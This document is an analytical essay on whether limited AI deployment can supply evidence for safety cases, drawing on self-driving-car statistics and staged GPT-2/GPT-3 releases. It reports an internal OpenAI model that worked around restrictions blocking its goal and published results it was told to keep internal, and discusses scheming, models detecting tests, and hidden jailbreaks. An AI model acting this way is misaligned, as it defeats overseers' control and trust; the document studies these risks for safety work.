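# Limited deployment as a source of evidence for AI safety cases

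## What a safety case lacks and how limited deployment might supply it

Limited deployment opens a new AI model to a restricted set of outside users before, or instead of, general release, when anyone who signs up or pays can use it. Developers may choose limited deployment because they cannot yet show that the model is safe for everyone to use, and hope that restricted use will produce the missing evidence. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what evidence is missing, which depends on the argument the developer is trying to complete.

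### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Other industries, including aerospace and car manufacturing, have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method might apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models. In this scheme, the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, a separate reviewer checks it, and then the decision-makers read it. The developer bears the burden of proof, because everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

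Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imagined model, and its parts look roughly like this:

- The claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. They define unacceptable as a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The scope is use over the internet by anyone with a free account, while a second AI system flags suspected violations to staff. The case lapses after about a year's worth of improvement in prompting and supporting software, or after further training that takes more than a tenth of the original computing effort.
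- The argument is that such an event would require certain capabilities, and that the model has none of them.
- The evidence consists of test results, a consultation of experts on which capabilities matter, a forecast of how far the model could improve after release, and a report from outside red-teamers, people whom the developer commissions to make the system fail or to get past its safeguards.

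A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument, which has to explain why a model that fails those tests could not contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe the same structure as a precise claim, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. They add that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how far test results generalise as one of the unsolved problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether the method suits such a fast-changing technology at all.

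The scope of a safety case for limited deployment matters as much as its claim, because a case that holds for a hundred known customers does not carry over to a hundred million unknown users. Buhl and colleagues want every safety case to specify which changes would require an updated one, such as wider access.

### The inability argument and why it lapses

The imagined model's case is an inability argument, which claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing at all. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. Experts first list the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. They then design proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out any of those plans. Testers train the model specifically on these tasks, so that a poor score reflects a lack of ability rather than reluctance.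 If the model still fails, and if the experts have thought of roughly what a real adversary would think of, the model is safe in any realistic setting, even with every safeguard removed. A developer that can make this argument has little need of limited deployment, at least for that danger, because it does not matter who the users are.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. The company argued first that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and second that Gemini did not have enough of both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers praised the clarity of the case but considered the first step weak. DeepMind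 had supported that step by comparing the model to human employees, whom ordinary oversight supposedly keeps from doing severe harm. The reviewers gave a counterexample that involved no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The reviewers also pointed out that awareness of its situation makes a model more useful, so the developer is working to build an ability that its safety case depends on the model lacking. This problem applies well beyond Gemini. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

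Inability arguments therefore work only for a short time, and for some dangers they have already stopped working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, several companies could not rule out through testing in 2025 that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. These companies could no longer make an inability argument for this danger, even though nobody had shown that the models could give such help, because the argument requires the developer to rule out the capability.

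### What laboratory tests leave open

After that, the developer can make two main arguments. The first is that its safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure around the model that prevents or detects harmful use, such as a refusal, a monitor or an account ban. The second is that the model behaves well even though it could do harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a third argument, which relies on the judgement of trusted AI advisers, but they reserve it for much more powerful systems.

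*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the safeguards route demands. In its example, a developer pays a red team to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many requests each member completes as the hours add up. The developer then uses these records to calculate risk. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than would-be attackers are willing to spend, few will succeed. The developer can compare the expected harm with the harm expected if it had never released the model. The example considers only novice attackers with less than $30,000.

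The resulting estimate depends on the assumptions that the requests resemble what attackers would ask, that the red-teamers are more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for, that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment, and that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. Laboratory work can make each assumption more plausible, but all of them are claims about what happens outside the laboratory.

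The claims in a safety case can also stop being true. Safeguards may weaken after release as the pool of adversaries grows because, according to the 2024 framework, users may collectively spend more effort on finding bypasses than the testers did. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Rare inputs could also set off catastrophic behaviour, according to the same framework. Such inputs can be too rare to turn up in a test sample but common enough to occur once many people use the model.

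An argument from good behaviour has both of these problems and a third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous tendency could go undetected until after release. The report calls the wider problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

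### The argument from real use

Developers who favour limited deployment seldom set out their reasoning step by step. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Tests before release miss some of what real users do with a model, and some of what the model does in their service.
2. Real use brings those things to light.
3. If the first users are few and known, the harm from whatever goes wrong stays within acceptable bounds.
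4. What the developer learns from them fills the gaps in the safety case for wider release.

It follows that a developer who cannot yet justify general release should begin with a limited one.

OpenAI has stated the first two premises most directly. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," the company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), where it also described releasing new systems to a steadily broadening group of people, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds the assumption that AI progress is continuous, and much of the policy depends on it. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If progress came in a sudden jump, experience with weaker systems would be much less useful. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company says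 it may restrict access to trusted users or deploy the model only in constrained environments.

Iterative deployment is broader than limited deployment. It includes releasing ChatGPT to the whole public and applying the lessons to later models. Premises 1 and 2 support both practices, but premises 3 and 4 are specific to a restricted stage, and OpenAI's general statements give them less support.

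The best recent evidence for the first two comes from internal use at OpenAI. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, such as working around restrictions that blocked its goal. Often each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows an entire task and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the missed cases to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several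 weeks. Real use exposed a gap, and the developer closed part of it before more people got access. However, the account is the company's own, and all the users were employees, so this falls one step short of limited deployment in the sense used here.

Holden Karnofsky makes a more general case for acting before the analysis is complete. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that the hard questions about AI and weapons may have no well-grounded answers until systems that clearly pose the danger exist. Mature risk management could take decades. He recommends early release and iteration: publish a rough version, notice what is wrong with it, and revise. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

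Karnofsky, however, wants companies to release their risk-management practices early, such as a commitment to add certain safeguards if a test finds a certain capability. He does not argue for releasing models early to learn from them, and his argument does not justify doing so, because a company can replace a poor policy but may be unable to repair the damage from a poor release. His reasoning better supports provisional rules for a limited deployment. A developer could publish an exit criterion, a condition set in advance that decides whether it will widen, prolong or end the deployment, and then revise the criterion as it gains experience.

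Official guidance has moved some way towards this. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives phased access as an example of a safety measure, with access starting with registered users and widening after successful monitoring. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats deployment as a governed stage with clear criteria for release, update and retraction.

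### Five kinds of evidence and who can produce them

Premise 4 is vague because a developer can learn at least five things from use and must learn them from different people.

| Evidence from use | What it could add to the safety case | Users who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in practice | Whether the model can do in real work what the tests suggested, dangerous skills included | Skilled professionals with real tasks and tools |
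| Attempted misuse | What attackers ask for, how often, and how they disguise it | People with bad intentions, who mostly arrive with open access |
| Safeguard failures | Which bypasses work and how long they take to find | Anyone who pushes against the safeguards: red-teamers, bounty hunters, curious members of the public |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | What the safeguards cost, and how much tighter they could be | Ordinary users, above all those in fields close to the danger, such as biology or computer security |
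| The model's own misbehaviour | Whether it oversteps its instructions during long, realistic work | Anyone who gives it such work and lets the developer monitor it, employees included |

Many limited deployments admit a vetted cohort of users who have passed a check of their identity and intended use of the model. Such a cohort can produce good evidence about practical capability, wrongly blocked requests and the model's own misbehaviour. Wrongly blocked requests matter for safety as well as convenience. A developer that knows how often its misuse classifier (a separate AI system that flags or blocks harmful-looking requests and answers) stops legitimate work can judge how strict to make the classifier.

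The cohort provides the weakest evidence about attempted misuse. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would seriously try to misuse the model. A general release to 100 million people would reach about 1,000 such attackers, while a randomly chosen cohort of 10,000 would include 0.1 on average, and vetting is meant to reduce that number further. The developer cannot easily fill this gap by imagining what attackers would do. When OpenAI reviewed its first two years of selling access to language models, it found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

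How much a limited deployment reveals about safeguard failures depends on whether the cohort uses the same safeguards as the later public release. If it does, its members will come across some of the weaknesses. The developer may well want to relax the safeguards for trusted users so that security researchers can do their work, but the deployment would then provide almost no evidence about whether the public version's safeguards would work.

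### Reasons for doubt

The main objection is that vetted users are unrepresentative. The developer picked them because they seemed unlikely to attack, so the absence of attacks among them is little evidence of how other users would behave. Even with representative users, a period without attacks proves less than one might expect, for simple arithmetical reasons.

The other main objection is that limited deployment may only postpone a decision. Without an exit criterion, the developer's next step need not depend on what happens in the cohort, and it can widen access on the date it had already planned. Delay alone does not complete the safety case, though it may still be worthwhile if others use the time to prepare. Critics argue that it can also add risks.

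The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI's assumption of continuity in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that important phase changes can occur between one model and the next, after which earlier precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. This seems to be a stronger objection to applying lessons from one model to its successor than to widening access to a single model, because in the second case the users change but the system stays largely the same.

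Feakins and colleagues raise a deeper objection from safety engineering, which is that AI developers call a system safe because they could not find problems with it around the time of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is approved on the basis of careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. On this view, three months without incident in a vetted cohort would lengthen the test record but would not strengthen the rest of the safety case. OpenAI came closer to what these engineers ask for with its long-running model, because it changed the training and the design of the safeguards in response to failures.

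A restricted stage may also not matter much for most releases, because most new models are only slightly more capable than those already available. A narrow first release then does little to make the transition more gradual, and an attacker whom the developer turns away can do nearly as well with an earlier model. A developer that tests thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, makes its safeguards hard to bypass and monitors use would gain little more from a restricted stage.

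Both halves of that doubt hold only under certain conditions. A small step matters a great deal once small gains in ability could make catastrophic misuse possible, and the companies that in 2025 could not rule out help with biological weapons were at or near that point. Few would claim that any developer does all the other things well. Where the conditions fail, a developer can restrict features as well as who has access. It might at first withhold fine-tuning, which lets users retrain the model, and the more powerful kinds of scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Or it might grant these features only to trusted users and as many others as it can watch closely.

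### The smaller safety case

The argument looks circular. Developers want limited deployment to supply evidence for a safety case, but limited deployment means using a model that they cannot show to be safe. It therefore needs its own safety case, and if that case required the same missing evidence, limited deployment could never begin.

The way out is to claim less and to rest the claim on different grounds. Buhl and colleagues expect that more capable systems may need cases of narrower scope, for specific applications instead of general release. For a limited deployment the claim might be that this model, in the hands of these forty organisations, under these conditions and for three months, does not pose unacceptable risk. Several things can support it:

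- The users have proved their identity, stated their purpose and signed terms that expose them to consequences.
- The model runs on the developer's own servers, so nobody can copy it or remove its safeguards.
- The users are few enough for staff to examine whatever the monitors flag.
- The developer can cut off access within hours, and has practised doing so.
- Permission expires on a fixed date unless a fresh assessment renews it.

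These are mostly claims about people, contracts and computer security, so an auditor can check them without understanding how the model works internally. This avoids the circularity, at least for misuse. The problem remains if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for download, because nobody can recall them and the developer can't scale back the deployment.

The smaller case is harder to make for other dangers. Having few users limits harms that grow with the number of users, such as mass fraud, but it does much less to limit the harm that one stolen account could cause, or one run of a model that acts outside its limits. OpenAI's long-running model had few users, all of them staff working under monitoring. The model still published results that it had been told to keep internal, and outsiders were able to build on them even though OpenAI quickly took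 them down. The damage was slight, but premise 3 had failed. The developer needs an argument that its controls would hold against dangers of this sort even if the model worked against them. That argument has to rest on laboratory tests, whose limits were the reason for deploying the model.

Vetting, close monitoring and withheld features make the smaller case easier to defend but also make the cohort less like the public, and no choice of cohort removes this trade-off. A developer who wanted evidence would have to loosen these restrictions one at a time and treat each change as a new scope that needs its own safety case. A rule in Clymer and colleagues' 2025 safety case for safeguards would suit this sequence. Their developer estimates the risk one month ahead and strengthens the safeguards, or in extreme situations restricts access, before the estimate reaches the threshold. The month is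 a placeholder for the time the developer needs to notice a problem and respond.

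## How much failure-free use proves: self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have faced a similar problem for longer than AI companies have. They cannot show in advance that a car is safe enough for public roads, and the most convincing evidence would be a great many miles driven on those roads without serious accidents. Researchers have therefore worked out how much confidence failure-free use (a period of operation with no observed failures) can justify. Their results are discouraging for developers who hope to prove safety through use alone, but more helpful for those who only want to justify the next small step.

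### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same unknown probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. After n clean uses, one can ask how large p could be before such a record would be surprising. By convention, statisticians count an outcome with less than a 5% chance as surprising, so the largest plausible p solves this equation:

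(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent uses without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a thousand uses without failure rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.

Suppose a vetted cohort sends a model a million requests and none leads to serious harm. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in a million. If the model handles a billion requests a day after general release, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 serious failures a day. The true number could well be zero, but we couldn't tell which from the clean record. For very rare events, the rule requires impractically long periods of use. The imagined safety case in the previous section allowed a yearly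 chance of catastrophe of one in ten million, and confirming that by use alone would take about 30 million years of clean operation.

The "95%" means that a system any worse than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safer than the bound. Calculating that probability requires starting with some belief about the system's safety before the trial.

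### Miles needed to match human drivers

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND on how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

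Even this distance is a minimum, because it assumes that no deaths occur. Cars as safe as the average human driver would cause about three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. Cars ten times safer would still cause at least one death about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how much driving it would take to estimate the death rate, rather than only put an upper limit on it. Estimating a rate near the human one to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

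Injury rates and ordinary crash rates are much easier to measure because these events are more common. Police and other sources recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars at least match that rate. The same holds for AI models. A few weeks with a modest cohort can show how often a misuse classifier blocks legitimate work, because this happens frequently. Trials are least able to measure the events that matter most to a safety case, because those events are rare.

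Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They called for other ways to demonstrate safety and for regulation that can adapt as the technology develops, but warned that some uncertainty would remain regardless.

### Justifying the next step

The RAND calculation uses no information about the car from before its first mile, although the developer has already run simulations, driven on closed tracks and checked the software. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, because it starts from a prior belief and updates it on new evidence. In its usual form, however, it requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the data contained plenty of failures, but it can determine the answer when there are none. *Assessing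 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that assumptions added merely to complete the prior "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for example an 80% chance that the failure rate is below some very low level. The assessor then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

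Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use this method to plan the growth of a fleet. They don't ask whether a car is safe enough for its whole life. They ask how likely it is to get through a limited further period without a mishap. In the simplest version, the assessor has a prior belief P that the system contains no dangerous fault at all. Otherwise it has some unknown failure rate q. After T clean uses, the chance of getting through another k × T uses is:

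[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The numerator is the chance of surviving both periods, and the denominator is the chance of surviving the one that has already passed. The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value is in the middle, because a system with a very high failure rate would probably have failed already, while one with a tiny failure rate would be unlikely to fail in the next period.

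Suppose that P is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the trial. In the worst case, a faulty system had about a 69% chance of getting through the trial without a mishap and has only about a 16% chance of getting through the next period without one. The overall chance of no mishap in the next period is still 94%, because the system is probably not faulty.

Bishop and colleagues also work through an example for test cars on public roads. The developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres, and wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each stage of testing. One car that drives for a month without a mishap then justifies three cars for the following month. If the fleet grows to nine cars in the third month and stops there, it will have completed 13 car-months, which justify another 39, or a little over four months for nine cars.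 (The accident rate in this example is low but not zero, so the calculation is an approximation that holds only for a short early phase.)

How far a developer can go depends on the prior belief and on the size of the next step. This table, which uses their figures, gives the prior belief that the developer needs:

| Next period, relative to clean use so far | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
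|---|---|---|---|
| One twenty-fifth | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| One hundred times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Someone who gives the system only even odds of being fault-free can still be 95% confident that the next step will be free of failures, provided that it involves no more than a fifth of the driving already done without one. In the bottom row, the prior belief that the system is fault-free has to be about as high as the confidence the developer wants, so the trial adds almost nothing.

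That bottom row describes many AI releases. Suppose 10,000 vetted people have used a model for three months without a mishap, and the developer was 92% confident beforehand that it had no dangerous fault. By the table, this record supports five times as much further use, which would be 15 months for the same 10,000 people or about an hour for 100 million. A developer who wanted to stay within the method's limits would have to widen access through many intermediate stages.

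*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) had already applied the idea to airliners. Test flights are far too few to predict safety over the tens of millions of flights that a successful type will make. When regulators certify a new type, they need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

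### Where the prior belief comes from

The method still needs a prior belief, which has to come from design, testing and analysis, and a wrong prior can do a lot of damage. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where expensive safety assessments were badly mistaken.

Strigini (2025) calculates how much such doubt adds to risk. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in a hundred chance. A passenger on a brand-new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. Safe operation under strict monitoring helps mainly by lowering the probability that they were. Similarly, if a developer is 90% sure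 that a model's safeguards work, most of the remaining risk comes from the 10% chance that they don't, and a restricted stage is useful to the extent that it would expose safeguards that don't work.

Bishop and colleagues report that even someone who starts out 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it meets the target. That is a quarter of the RAND figure, but still far more than a developer could drive before launch.

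### The assumptions

The calculations also depend on several conditions, which Bishop and colleagues set out openly:

- The system stays the same. A software update can introduce faults that the old record doesn't cover, unless the developer can show that the change did not make the system less safe.
- Future use resembles past use. A summer of driving says little about winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region in which the later fleet will operate.
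- Mishaps are independent, or rare enough that treating them as independent does little harm.
- No mishap has occurred. In this version of the method, a single one destroys all the confidence that the trial has built up.

They expect these conditions to hold for something like a driverless truck in a mine, which does a limited job in a controlled place and rarely changes. For cars that millions of consumers will use, they recommend the method only for the early phase. Even an acceptably safe car will have accidents if enough people use it for long enough, and developers keep changing the software. AI models are more like the consumer car, because developers retrain them, adjust their safeguards and add tools, sometimes within weeks, and users keep finding new uses for them.

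Some later work tries to relax the second condition. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a failure-free record in one setting counts as evidence in another. In its example, a car has driven safely through autumn and winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that spring and summer will be no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free driving scenarios from autumn and winter then replace only about 120 in spring and summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

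The result is discouraging because moving from winter to summer driving makes the task easier. Opening an AI system to the public after limiting it to vetted users is more like moving from summer to winter, so there is little reason to assume that the new setting is no worse.

### What Waymo's record adds

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has by far the largest public record of driverless operation. It passed its first million miles without a human at the wheel in January 2023, according to its paper *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By the rule of three, a million miles without a death would have ruled out only death rates more than about 275 times the rate for human drivers. Waymo had to launch before road data could show whether its cars were less deadly than human drivers.

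Since then the evidence has become much stronger. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

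The total is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but that number applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. After three and a half years of expansion, the company can show a large effect on injuries but still cannot answer Kalra and Paddock's question.

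The human benchmarks also leave out freeways, where Waymo has still driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would weaken the statistics. That is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it gives less assurance about the current version. Waymo also publishes these figures itself, although anyone can check the crash counts against reports it must file with the US road safety regulator.

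An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers that number, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. A count of failures is weak evidence of safety unless we also know how many times a failure could have happened.

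Waymo's growth has also come to look like the gradual expansion that Bishop and colleagues recommend. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of more than 220 million miles through March 2026, so the following quarter added about 50 million, less than a quarter of everything before it. Steps of that size need only a modest prior belief. (The formula for a clean record no longer applies, since the cars do have crashes, but at this scale ordinary statistics can measure the more common kinds.)

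### Updating the safety case after launch

Waymo uses a safety case, with its own tests and acceptance criteria, to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release. It does not base that decision on its crash record, which it uses to check whether the process works. If cars that passed the process go on to crash as rarely as predicted, the company has more reason to trust the process in the next city.

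Engineers make this check more precise with safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. If the claim is that the car nearly always detects pedestrians in time to brake gently, the indicator might be the number of hard stops for pedestrians per thousand miles. This is a leading indicator, because hard stops, near misses and similar events can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators measure the harm itself, such as injuries. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to keep the safety case up to date using both kinds.

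Some researchers want to do the same for frontier AI, under the name of dynamic safety cases. The developer would link each claim about a model to live data and reopen the argument when the data no longer fit. For a model with a misuse classifier, the links might look like this (the thresholds are only illustrations):

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator after release | When to reopen the case |
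|---|---|---|
| A skilled attacker needs at least 40 hours to find a bypass | Hours that bounty hunters report spending on each bypass | Someone finds one in under 20 hours |
| The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests | Share of harmful requests that a slower, more thorough review finds it missed | The share rises above 5% |
| Staff close a known bypass within two days | Time from report to fix | Any fix takes longer than four days |

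A table like this could also supply exit criteria for a limited deployment. The developer would widen access once the indicators had stayed within their thresholds for a stated amount of use. Much of the practical detail is missing, however. Buhl and colleagues list when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question that still needs research.

An indicator is also only as reliable as the records behind it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. Similarly, a misuse classifier can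 flag harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and a developer that reports only its overall accuracy hides how often it misses harmful ones.

They also note that when the monitor does brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A developer that blocks a suspicious request has even less evidence, because it usually can't find out what the user would have done with the answer.

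### Why misuse is harder to measure

The statistics work for self-driving cars because hazards such as rain and careless drivers occur at a fairly stable rate, and nobody arranges them to find the car's weak points. People who want to misuse an AI model search for its weak points, which breaks the assumptions behind the rule of three in several ways.

An attacker who finds a bypass during a limited deployment can keep it secret until general release, when monitoring is thinner and a new account is easier to get. The failure-free record up to that point would be accurate, but it would provide no evidence about what happens afterwards.

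Attempts to bypass an AI system's safeguards also aren't independent. Once one person posts a working bypass online, thousands can copy it, and a safeguard that had almost never failed may start to fail most of the time. Self-driving cars do have faults in common, but other road users don't pass around instructions for triggering them.

A limited deployment could also run for years without a serious attack to test its safeguards. The previous section's randomly chosen cohort of 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of containing no serious attacker, and vetting raises that chance further.

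Finally, misuse is easy to miss. People notice when a car hits something, and the law requires the company to report it. But a successful attack on a language model may look like an ordinary conversation about chemistry, and the attacker will want it to look that way. Developers usually rely on imperfect monitors to detect attacks, so they may not know how many took place or how many succeeded.

### A worked example

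In a hypothetical example, a developer has built a safeguard that is either weak, failing in 10% of determined attacks, or strong, failing in 0.1%. The developer initially considers the two equally likely.

Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be weak, with a 90% chance of holding against a determined attack, or strong, with a 99.9% chance. If one such attack takes place and the safeguard holds, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is weak from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or 47%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

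A weak safeguard has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of surviving fifty independent attacks, while a strong one has a probability of 0.999^50, or about 95%. If the safeguard survives all fifty, the probability that it is weak falls to about 0.5%.

If the developer notices only half of the failures, a weak safeguard appears to fail in 5% of attacks instead of 10%, and the developer has a 7.7% chance of noticing no failures in fifty attacks. After the same fifty attacks with no noticed failures, the probability that the safeguard is weak is now about 7%, more than ten times as high as before. Getting it back to 0.5% would take about 103 attacks without a noticed failure, roughly twice as many.

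The table gives the probability that the safeguard is weak in these and some other cases:

| Attacks with no failure noticed | Developer notices every failure | Notices half | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7% | 38% |

The calculation depends on how many real attacks the safeguard faced and how likely the developer was to notice a failure, not on the number of users. Ten thousand vetted users who never attack leave the odds unchanged, while fifty serious attempts by a handful of hired experts can nearly settle the question. More users help only if they bring more attacks or make failures easier to notice. Hours of determined testing, such as those spent on the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, are therefore better evidence than the size of a user base.

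A single failure would also be strong evidence, and the developer shouldn't dismiss it as a fluke. If the developer notices every failure and sees one in the fifty attacks, the probability that the safeguard is weak is about 38%, compared with 0.5% if it sees none.

The example makes the evidence look stronger than it would be, because it allows only two kinds of safeguard, when in reality the failure rate could be anything. By the rule of three, fifty attacks without a safeguard failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. On the earlier assumption, general release to 100 million people would bring about 1,000 serious attackers, so if each tried once, we would expect one to succeed. That would be an excellent result for a safeguard against mass-produced spam, but it might be a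 disaster if the attacker were seeking a biological weapon.

The fifty attacks also have to differ from each other. If ten testers try variations on the same trick, their attempts may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. A developer can get more varied attacks by hiring people with different skills and paying bounties for new methods. It can also record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that it knows how many attacks there were.

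The developer can also measure its chance of noticing a failure. Testers who have found a working bypass can use it secretly among the normal traffic, and the developer can count how many of these planted attacks its monitors catch. If they catch only half, the developer should use the middle column of the table to interpret its clean record. Even that may be too optimistic, since real attackers will probably try harder than the testers to stay hidden.

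## GPT-2 and GPT-3: the first staged releases

OpenAI's first staged releases of language models were GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020. It published weaker versions of GPT-2 before the strongest one, and anyone could download each version. It kept GPT-3 on its own servers and chose who could use it. As a result, OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3 but saw little of how they used GPT-2.

### Four sizes in nine months

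OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The largest version could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it usually needed a few tries. It also sometimes made factual mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first and called the decision an experiment.

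The versions differ in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. More parameters generally made the text more reliable.

| 2019 | Version made public | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process and a template agreement for sharing models |
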